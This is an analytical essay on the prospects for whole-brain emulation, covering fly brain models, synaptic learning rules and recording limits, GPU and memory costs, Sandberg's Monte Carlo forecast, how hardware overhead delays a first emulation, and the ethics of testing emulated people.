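Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Philip Shiu's model of the fly brain just passes the 90% threshold and has only one adjustable setting, but when his team tested 164 of its predictions about feeding and grooming against experiments, 91% were right. Wiring therefore determines quite a lot of what these circuits do.

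But the feeding and grooming circuits are among those that fly researchers understand best. The model's neurons are also silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a real brain is always active. Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody has yet simulated a fly brain in its resting state, with every neuron firing at its normal background rate.

Simulated flies with bodies can seem closer to whole-brain emulation than they are. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a simulated fly that walks, flies and makes sharp turns like a real one. They controlled it with an artificial neural network trained to imitate real flies and earn rewards, without using any of the fly's wiring. In another project, NeuroMechFly, researchers gave a simulated fly a visual system based on a partial connectome and had it follow another fly, but they used a fairly simple controller for its movements.

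Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that anyone has emulated a fly. Better evidence would come from switching off particular neurons in the model and in living flies, and seeing whether both go wrong in the same way. A trained controller with no fly neurons in it couldn't be tested this way. Zanichelli and colleagues want the field to adopt this kind of test.

### Learning, and brains too big to record

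An emulation without lasting changes in its synapses couldn't form new memories, and the LessWrong memo suggests it might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Researchers have equations for how synapses change in laboratory experiments, but nobody knows whether the same equations hold during normal brain activity. To find out, they would need to watch individual synapses in a living brain for days, but the methods that image synapses sharply enough destroy the tissue.

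Small errors in these rules could matter a lot. Antidepressants and lack of sleep only slightly alter the chemistry of learning, but they can noticeably change how someone feels and remembers. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might at first be recognisable as the original person but gradually become someone else.

The memo proposes growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in many different ways and recording how they change. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed. Most of the work might need doing only once, though, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in how their synapses learn.

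For mammals, the shortage of recordings is far worse. The best optical methods can record about a million mouse neurons twice a second, or 2 million measurements per second. Schons calculates that recording a whole brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements per second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. Current methods therefore fall short by a factor of 7,000 for the mouse and more than 8 million for the human.

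Schons and his co-authors on the 2025 report expect this gap to remain. Their plan is to scan and record the same small animals, learn rules that predict a neuron's behavior from its shape and molecules, and then apply those rules to scans of larger brains. Schons calls the last step speculative. If it doesn't work, a perfect scan and a huge computer would not be enough to emulate a human brain.

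Researchers could also scan the wrong things. The first human scan destroys the brain, so if they later discover that they needed to stain another protein, they can't scan that brain again. An unfinished model can therefore delay the scan as well.

### Enough computers for a simple emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues call the shortage of data "a more fundamental limitation" than the hardware bottlenecks in memory and communication. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest neuron models would take about 20,000 GPUs, and a mouse brain about 20.

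The LessWrong memo adds learning to the more detailed of the report's two computing scenarios and estimates that 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of GPU that NVIDIA makes for AI, would be needed. Renting them would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The low end looks optimistic. By the memo's estimate, the synapses would fill 3 to 5 petabytes, and each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing them all would take about 38,000 to 63,000 GPUs. Using only 10,000 would mean leaving out a large share of the synapses, and nobody knows how that would affect the emulated person.

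Even 60,000 GPUs would be a tiny part of the world's supply. The memo quotes a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. An emulation that needed 40,000 H100s would use 0.1% of that forecast supply. With an overhead of 100 it would use a tenth, and with an overhead of 1,000 it would use all of it.

A 1,000-fold overhead is quite possible. In Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, adding the concentrations of small molecules to a compartment model multiplies the arithmetic by 1,000 and the memory by 100. So the claim that hardware isn't the main obstacle is reasonable for an emulation with simple neurons, but not for one whose builders include some chemistry in case it matters.

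Even with enough chips, a simulation may not run in real time. Schons reports that Wenlian Lu's 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons ran 120 times slower than real time. It covered about five minutes of brain activity, so it must have taken around ten hours to run. The GPUs spent much of that time waiting for data from one another.

Slow emulation could also delay the model, because researchers have to run an emulation to find out what is wrong with it. At 120 times slower than real time, one simulated day takes four months, so testing whether an emulated person still remembers something a week later would take more than two years. So an inefficient early emulation might arrive late because its builders couldn't test it often enough, even if the final obstacle looks like neuroscience.

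### Sandberg's model of which comes last

The most explicit forecast is Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the results. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures, and in each one the first emulation arrived on the latest of three dates:

arrival = max(hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

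He chose the inputs as follows:

- Level of detail: centred on detailed electrical models of neurons, with a spread of about one level either way. The roadmap's tables then give the computing needed.
- Budget for the computer: between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely.
- Price of computing: a curve that rises and then levels off, fitted to random samples of historical data.
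- Start of serious work on scanning: any time in the next 30 years.
- Scanning: about 10 years from that start, give or take 10.
- Neuroscience: a wider distribution from the same start, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The hardware date is the first year in which the budget buys enough computing to run one emulation in real time. Sandberg ran the model with two sets of data on computer prices:

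| | Koh and Magee's price data | Nordhaus's price data |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival, if it ever happens | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of the results | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Arrival before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% |
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% |

Hardware is either last or never good enough in about 65% of all futures with the first price dataset and 67% with the second. In the three "last" rows, changing the dataset makes neuroscience the main obstacle instead of hardware. But those rows add up to about 100% in each column, so they seem to leave out the futures in which computers never become good enough. This omission explains most of the apparent change.

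In this model, hardware is the main obstacle, while Zanichelli and colleagues think data is. Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the computing power required. The roadmap gives 10²² FLOP/s for compartment models, whereas the more detailed scenario in the 2025 report needs around 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a human brain if the program skips idle synapses. With a requirement tens of thousands of times lower, the hardware would be ready much earlier. Sandberg's $1 billion limit also looks low now that Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions in total.

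Sandberg's result depends heavily on how much detail an emulation needs. Emulation can arrive early because a crude brain model turns out to be enough, while more of the late arrivals involve emulations that need a lot of computing. In Sandberg's model, emulation will probably never be feasible if it has to go down to roughly the level of proteins.

Sandberg's model also leaves out the extra hardware needed if builders simulate the brain in more detail than necessary. It randomly samples the level of detail an emulation needs and assumes that builders use exactly that level. If they don't know the level and choose a finer one to be safe, the hardware date moves later while the scanning and modelling dates stay the same, so hardware would be last more often.

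He acknowledged that the model mostly combines his own guesses. The neuroscience input is the weakest, because nobody can say how long an open-ended problem will take before knowing what kind of problem it is.

### More recent forecasts

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish within three to eight years, for about $100 million. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report he co-wrote, gives a timeline of "within the decade" for animals with fewer than a million neurons, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions. If emulating a small animal works, Schons expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

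He based these optimistic guesses on trends and dozens of conversations with experts rather than calculating them from a model. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the date for a human emulation could slip by 20 to 50 years, to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. His forecast assumes that data and funding determine the timing and that big enough computers will be available when needed.

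Schons's late-2040s date is also for an easier goal than Sandberg's. He expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains rather than reproduce a specific person. He gives no date for the further step of reproducing one person's memories and personality.

The LessWrong memo largely accepts Schons's dates and concludes that emulation won't arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. Its author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. The memo's agreement with Schons is weak evidence for the dates, because it relies mainly on the 2025 report and its author used an AI system for many of the calculations.

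### Would AI change the order?

AI is already speeding up the scan. PATHFINDER reduces the proofreading work that was the largest cost in Wellcome's estimate, and further progress could make proofreading almost free. AI could also write faster simulation software and choose more informative experiments.

It can't do much about the physical work. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole project as much as it speeds up some of its parts, because the work has dozens of steps that depend on one another and many of them involve handling tissue. The memo imagines that superintelligent AI already exists and estimates how long the remaining steps would take:

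- Working out how neurons respond and learn: 3 to 12 months, because lab-grown neurons need 1 to 3 months to mature before each round of experiments
- Scanning and emulating at least one mouse: 2 to 4 months
- Preparing, scanning and reconstructing a human brain: 2 to 4 months

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. According to the memo, six months is very optimistic and more than a year is more realistic.

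Even that may be too fast. A three-month scan would need about 64,000 of the microscopes, which nobody has yet designed, and someone would have to build them during the earlier steps. According to the memo, an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed, so testing it over a year of simulated life would take at least another ten weeks, and the first attempt is unlikely to pass.

The list has no step for building a computer because the memo assumes that the AI industry will already have bought the chips, which is reasonable if the simulated neurons are simple. On this view, AI makes hardware even less likely to be ready last, because it creates demand for huge clusters and helps write more efficient code for them. It also speeds up the analysis of scans, which leaves experiments on living neurons as the slowest part.

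AI could also make the arrival more sudden. In Sandberg's model, when neuroscience comes last, computers have usually been powerful enough for some time, and a project can run many emulations as soon as it can run one. In about half of his futures, $1 million would pay for fewer than 1,000 emulations at that point, but in some it would pay for billions. When hardware comes last, people would have more warning, because they would see working animal emulations for years before anyone could afford to emulate a human.

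## How long would inefficiency delay a first emulation, and how soon would its cost fall?

A first emulation that needs 1,000 times as much hardware as an efficient one would arrive about 13 years later if the limit is arithmetic speed, 29 years if it is memory bandwidth, and 41 years if it is the links between chips. These figures assume that hardware keeps improving at past rates, the budget stays the same, and the computer is the last thing to be ready. A bigger budget, or running the emulation slowly, could remove most of the delay.

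After the first successful emulation, the cost could fall quickly as researchers remove detail that the emulation doesn't need. How quickly it falls depends on whether they can tell which simplifications are harmless.

### Turning overhead into years

Suppose hardware improves by a factor of g every T years. After t years it has improved by g^(t/T), and an emulation with an overhead of H becomes affordable when that improvement equals H:

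g^(t/T) = H, so t = T × ln(H) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and t is the time since an efficient emulation would have become affordable. The delay grows with the logarithm of the overhead, so an overhead of a million causes only twice the delay of an overhead of 1,000.

For growth rates, Zanichelli and colleagues rely on Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*. Over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server chips rose 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 30-fold. That is about 3, 1.6 and 1.4 times every two years. For an overhead of 1,000:

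- Arithmetic speed: 2 × ln(1,000) / ln(3) = 12.6 years
- Memory bandwidth: 2 × ln(1,000) / ln(1.6) = 29.4 years
- Links between chips: 2 × ln(1,000) / ln(1.4) = 41.1 years

The 13-year figure is probably too optimistic for brain simulations. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which memory bandwidth and the delay in sending messages between chips were key bottlenecks for every kind of neuron simulation it covered, from point neurons to compartment models. A program limited by memory bandwidth will run only about 20 times faster after 13 years, while chips' peak arithmetic speed rises a thousandfold.

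### Do the growth rates still hold?

More recent data give similar delays for arithmetic and somewhat longer ones for memory. The most thorough check is *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which covers chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published earlier figures in *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). Rahman (2024) updated its figure for arithmetic in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*.

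| What limits the emulation | Source | Doubling time (years) | Delay for an overhead of 1,000 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Gholami and colleagues | 1.3 | 13 |
| Arithmetic, 16-bit numbers | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 1.43 | 14 |
| Arithmetic, 16-bit numbers | Rahman | 2.3 | 23 |
| Arithmetic, 32-bit numbers | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 1.67 | 17 |
| Arithmetic, 64-bit numbers | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2.05 to 3.79 | 20 to 38 |
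| Memory bandwidth | Gholami and colleagues | 2.9 | 29 |
| Memory size and bandwidth | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 3.29 to 3.41 | 33 to 34 |
| Memory bandwidth | Epoch AI | 4.1 | 41 |
| Links between chips | Gholami and colleagues | 4.1 | 41 |

The two 16-bit figures differ partly because Del Sozzo and colleagues count only NVIDIA's datacenter chips and combine ordinary arithmetic with the chips' special circuits for multiplying matrices. Combining them makes sense for AI programs, which spend most of their time multiplying matrices. A brain simulation may get little benefit from those circuits, because delivering spikes to scattered synapses is a very different task.

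Some of the past growth also came from lowering numerical precision, which chipmakers can't do indefinitely. Gholami and colleagues credit the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers with a more than tenfold increase in arithmetic speed. An emulation that needs more than 16-bit precision can't use that gain, and 64-bit arithmetic has improved more slowly because NVIDIA gives it a lower priority.

The gap between the growth rates of arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth may have narrowed recently. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold between NVIDIA's A100 and B200 chips, while memory bandwidth grew about fourfold. If these relative growth rates continued, the memory delay would be 1.4 times the arithmetic delay, rather than 2.3 times as on the older rates.

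With a fixed budget, performance per dollar matters more than performance per chip. Epoch AI finds that arithmetic per dollar spent on AI chips rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes 17 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 14 to 23 years. But growth was very uneven, at 6% a year until mid-2024 and then close to 100% a year as new chips replaced older ones. The delay would be almost 120 years at the slower rate and 10 years at the faster one.

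Memory bandwidth per dollar seems to improve much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that chip prices doubled about every five years, while memory bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 years. Dividing bandwidth by price suggests that bandwidth per dollar doubles only about once a decade, so a thousandfold gain could take a century. This is a rough calculation, and a competitor could undercut NVIDIA's prices, which include a high profit margin. Still, estimates of the delay based on chip specifications alone will be too short because they ignore rising prices.

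An emulation may also have a different overhead for each resource. On the roadmap's figures, simulating unneeded small molecules would create an overhead of 1,000 for arithmetic but only 100 for memory. At the growth rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, hardware would take about 14 years to make up the overhead in 16-bit arithmetic and about 22 years to make up the overhead in memory size. Memory would therefore determine when the emulation arrived, despite its smaller overhead.

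### What would shorten the delay?

A project with 100 times the budget can buy 100 times as many chips, which reduces an overhead of 1,000 to an effective overhead of 10:

- Arithmetic speed: 2 × ln(10) / ln(3) = 4.2 years
- Memory bandwidth: 2 × ln(10) / ln(1.6) = 9.8 years
- Links between chips: 2 × ln(10) / ln(1.4) = 13.7 years

The figure for links is the least reliable. Adding chips provides more memory and arithmetic, but each chip then has to exchange spikes with more of the other chips. One simulation of a patch of cortex ran more slowly on eight chips than on four.

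A project could realistically increase its budget a hundredfold from $10 million, but not from $10 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped grew by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, mostly because companies bought more chips rather than better ones. At that rate, an emulation project that kept a constant share of shipments would get a thousandfold increase in bandwidth in about five years, but its budget would have to grow as fast as the AI industry's.

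The emulation could also run more slowly, include fewer regions or use better software. The table shows how many years each change would save at the older growth rates. Its estimates are based on the neocortex's share of the brain's neurons and synapses, and on the gains that better code has brought to existing simulations.

| Change | Hardware needed falls by | Years saved if arithmetic is the limit | Years saved if memory bandwidth is the limit |
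|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 100 times larger | 100 times, relative to the budget | 8.4 | 19.6 |
| Running 10 times slower | 10 times | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Neocortex only | About 5 times for neurons, 1.25 to 2.3 times for synapses | Up to 3 | 1 to 3.5 |
| Better code | 1.4 to 10 times | 0.6 to 4.2 | 1.4 to 9.8 |

Independent reductions multiply, so the years they save add up. A project with 100 times the budget that also accepted a tenfold slowdown could run an emulation with 1,000-fold overhead without delay, provided the model fitted in memory.

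Omitting brain regions saves the least hardware, because a functional model of the missing parts would need some of its own. It could also do the most damage, because a person's neocortex might not work properly without the rest of the brain.

Builders could also choose chips designed for high memory bandwidth. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes a chip from the company Groq that keeps all its data in on-chip memory and reads it at about 80 terabytes per second. NVIDIA's H100 reads from memory at 3.3 terabytes per second, so switching to Groq's chip would increase bandwidth as much as more than 13 years of growth at the 1.6-fold rate. But each Groq chip holds only hundreds of megabytes, so emulating a human brain would take millions of them, as it would with Graphcore chips.

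### Running slowly saves processors but not memory

An emulation that runs at a tenth of human speed has ten times as long to do the same calculations, so it needs a tenth of the processors. It needs just as much memory, however, because it still has to store the state of every synapse between updates.

Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, describes how the economist Robin Hanson used this trade-off to estimate how slowly an emulated person might run. If C is the cost of enough processors for human speed, M is the cost of the memory and v is the speed relative to a human, then:

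total cost = C × v + M

At high speeds, processors account for most of the cost, so halving the speed nearly halves the total. When v falls to M / C, the two costs are equal. Halving the speed again saves only a quarter of the total, and each further halving saves less. Hanson took M / C as roughly the slowest speed worth using. His middle estimate was a ten-billionth of human speed. An emulated person running at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

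An emulation that does unnecessary arithmetic has a larger C, so its owners have more reason to run it slowly. If the unnecessary detail is in the synapses, M is also larger, and running it slowly helps less.

Hanson's very low speeds depend on cheap storage such as hard disks. Memory is already the main expense in AI chips. Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, estimates that it made up 63% of spending on components in late 2025, compared with about 13% for the parts that do the arithmetic. A builder who ran the emulation slowly on these chips would still have to pay for the memory.

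The 2025 report's more detailed scenario implies that emulating a human brain would require 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. That would fill 16,000 to 33,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. At $26,000 per chip, the 2025 price that Epoch AI uses, they would cost about $420 million to $850 million. Newer chips with 288 gigabytes would reduce the number of chips to between 4,500 and 9,000. None of these figures depends on how fast the emulation runs.

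Running an emulation slowly can still make its memory cheaper, because builders can use slower kinds. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) describes AI systems that keep the most urgent data in fast memory near the processors and the rest in cheaper, slower layers. A slow emulation could keep most of its synapse data in flash storage and load it when spikes arrive. It would need as many bytes as a fast emulation, but each byte would cost less.

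The acceptable speed of a first emulation depends on what people want from it. At a thousandth of human speed, simulating one day takes 2.7 years. That might be fast enough to show that emulation is possible, but hardly fast enough to hold a conversation.

### Would emulations arrive gradually or suddenly?

Hanson also divides the problem into computers, scans and cell models. He has argued that whether emulations arrive gradually or suddenly depends on which of the three matures last.

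If computer hardware is the last technology needed for emulation to arrive, the transition should be gradual, because the first emulations would be expensive and few, and anyone could follow the falling price of hardware.

If cell models are the last technology to be ready, there may already be enough computers to run many copies of the first emulation straight away. If scanning is last, the first emulated person could also be copied many times, but emulating a second person would need another expensive scan.

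Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, made a similar argument about human-level AI. They were responding to writers who expected cheap hardware to lead to human-level AI before 2060. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises their reasoning. If the software is easy, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as a leading project can afford the hardware, and there won't be much spare computing power to run more copies. If the software is hard, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once researchers find those ideas, they will have enough spare computing power, called a hardware overhang, to run many copies or much faster versions immediately.

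Sandberg concluded that an early arrival would probably be smooth and a late one sharp, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth. He thought hardware was more likely to be the limit for brain emulation than for AI, but that emulation could have a hardware overhang too if neuroscience were the obstacle.

An inefficient first emulation complicates this argument because it uses up some or all of the overhang. Suppose the model is ready L years after an efficient emulation would have become affordable. The same budget will then pay for this many copies:

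copies = g^(L/T) / H

If L is 20 years and available arithmetic triples every two years, an efficient emulation could start with about 59,000 copies. One with an overhead of 1,000 would start with about 59. If researchers later removed all the unnecessary detail, the same machines could run about 59,000.

| | Efficient first emulation | First emulation with an overhead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer last | One copy, then gradual growth as hardware improves | One copy about 13 years later, then a possible jump as detail comes out |
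| Model last, by 20 years | About 59,000 copies at once | About 59 copies at once, then up to 59,000 |

So a late arrival could still start fairly smoothly. It could also become sudden a few years later, when researchers worked out how to simplify the emulation. People who tracked only hardware prices wouldn't expect that jump.

Suppose the first emulation needs a $1 billion computer. If the price of arithmetic kept falling at its historical rate, hardware improvements alone would cut this to about $64 million in five years. If researchers also removed a thousandfold overhead during that time, the cost would be about $64,000.

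This example assumes that arithmetic accounts for the whole cost. Removing ion channels or compartments would do little to reduce the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on memory for synapses. For the cost to fall to $64,000, memory would also have to become much cheaper, or each synapse would have to be described with much less data.

### Is a working emulation easy to simplify?

There is good reason to expect fast progress after the first successful emulation. Koene (2011) points out that an emulation gives researchers access to every operation underlying a mind, so they can experiment with gradual, tentative changes. His aim was to improve minds, but the same access would also help researchers reduce the hardware an emulation needs.

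Researchers could test whether an emulation needs a particular kind of ion channel by saving its complete state, removing the channel from a copy and running both versions with the same inputs. If the two stayed similar enough, researchers could leave the channel out. If not, they would undo the change and try something else. They can't remove a kind of ion channel from a living person, observe the effect and then restore the person exactly.

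Builders wouldn't need a theory of the brain to do this. Like Moravec, Hanson thinks they need to understand only how each type of cell works, as he tells Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. They could remove parts by trial and error, but would find it harder to replace a thousand neurons with a simpler substitute, since they wouldn't know what those neurons compute together.

Trial and error takes a lot of computing, though. Suppose 1,000 details might be unnecessary and testing each one takes ten simulated minutes. If the emulation runs 120 times slower than real time, as the 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons did, each test takes 20 hours and all 1,000 take 2.3 years on one machine.

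Testing details one at a time may also miss combinations that matter. For example, two brain mechanisms may each compensate for the loss of the other, so a simulation could omit either one but not both. A thousand details form almost 500,000 pairs, far too many to test individually. Researchers could instead remove details in large groups and investigate only when something went wrong, which would take far fewer runs if most details could be removed without harm.

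Spare hardware would let researchers simplify an emulation faster, because they could run different tests on many copies at once. Progress would be fastest if computers had been powerful enough long before the model was ready, though researchers would then need the savings least. If the first emulation took up the only computer big enough to run it, every test would interrupt it, and its cost would fall more slowly.

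Researchers already plan to run tests on small pieces of brain and on animals first, which would avoid some of this problem. But they might then find the easiest savings before a human emulation ran, leaving those that can only be tested on a whole human brain.

### Losses that only time would reveal

Short tests can miss errors that build up slowly. Suppose a simplified learning rule makes certain synapses 0.01% stronger each day than they should be. During a ten-minute test, the error would be less than one part in a million. After ten years, those synapses would be 44% too strong, and the emulated person might have changed a great deal.

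Brains are probably chaotic, so even a harmless change could eventually produce a different sequence of spikes. Instead of comparing spikes directly, researchers would have to compare broader measures, such as how often the emulated person recalls a fact correctly, and those vary from one run to the next. If a measure typically varies by 10% between runs, reliably detecting a 1% loss takes about 1,600 independent runs of each version.

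Existing tests cover much shorter periods. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one of the most advanced, ZAPBench, in which a model receives ten seconds of recorded activity from a larval zebrafish. The model must then predict the next 30 seconds of activity for more than 70,000 neurons. A model could predict those 30 seconds well and still be wrong about everything the fish learns over a week.

They also describe an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal would pass if its behaviour were indistinguishable from the real animal's. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam. The test doesn't measure differences inside the brain, so a simplified emulation could pass it even if the simplification had removed something that building a dam doesn't require.

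Even on good hardware, testing an emulation through a year of simulated life takes a year at human speed, and researchers might have to repeat the test after every major simplification. They could release a cheaper version after a few weeks of testing, but they'd risk the person's memories and character.

Ethics may restrict testing more than hardware does. If a human emulation is conscious, a researcher who removes part of it to see what happens may be injuring someone. The test could cause confusion, pain or terror, and deleting the copy afterwards might amount to killing a person. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether an emulation is conscious, so researchers couldn't rule out these harms by watching how it behaves.

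The person being scanned could agree to such experiments beforehand. But that consent might not cover a copy that changes its mind, or one too damaged to say what it wants. If ethics committees treated emulations like human volunteers, they would probably limit risky tests and require researchers to stop when a copy asked. Researchers could then be limited to a few dozen slow experiments instead of a thousand quick ones.

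Some tests would raise fewer objections. Researchers could try simplifications on isolated circuits or on emulated mice, though mice may be conscious too. An emulated person might volunteer to try small, reversible changes and report the effects. That would be safer than removing parts from unwilling copies, but a person who had lost a memory might not notice.
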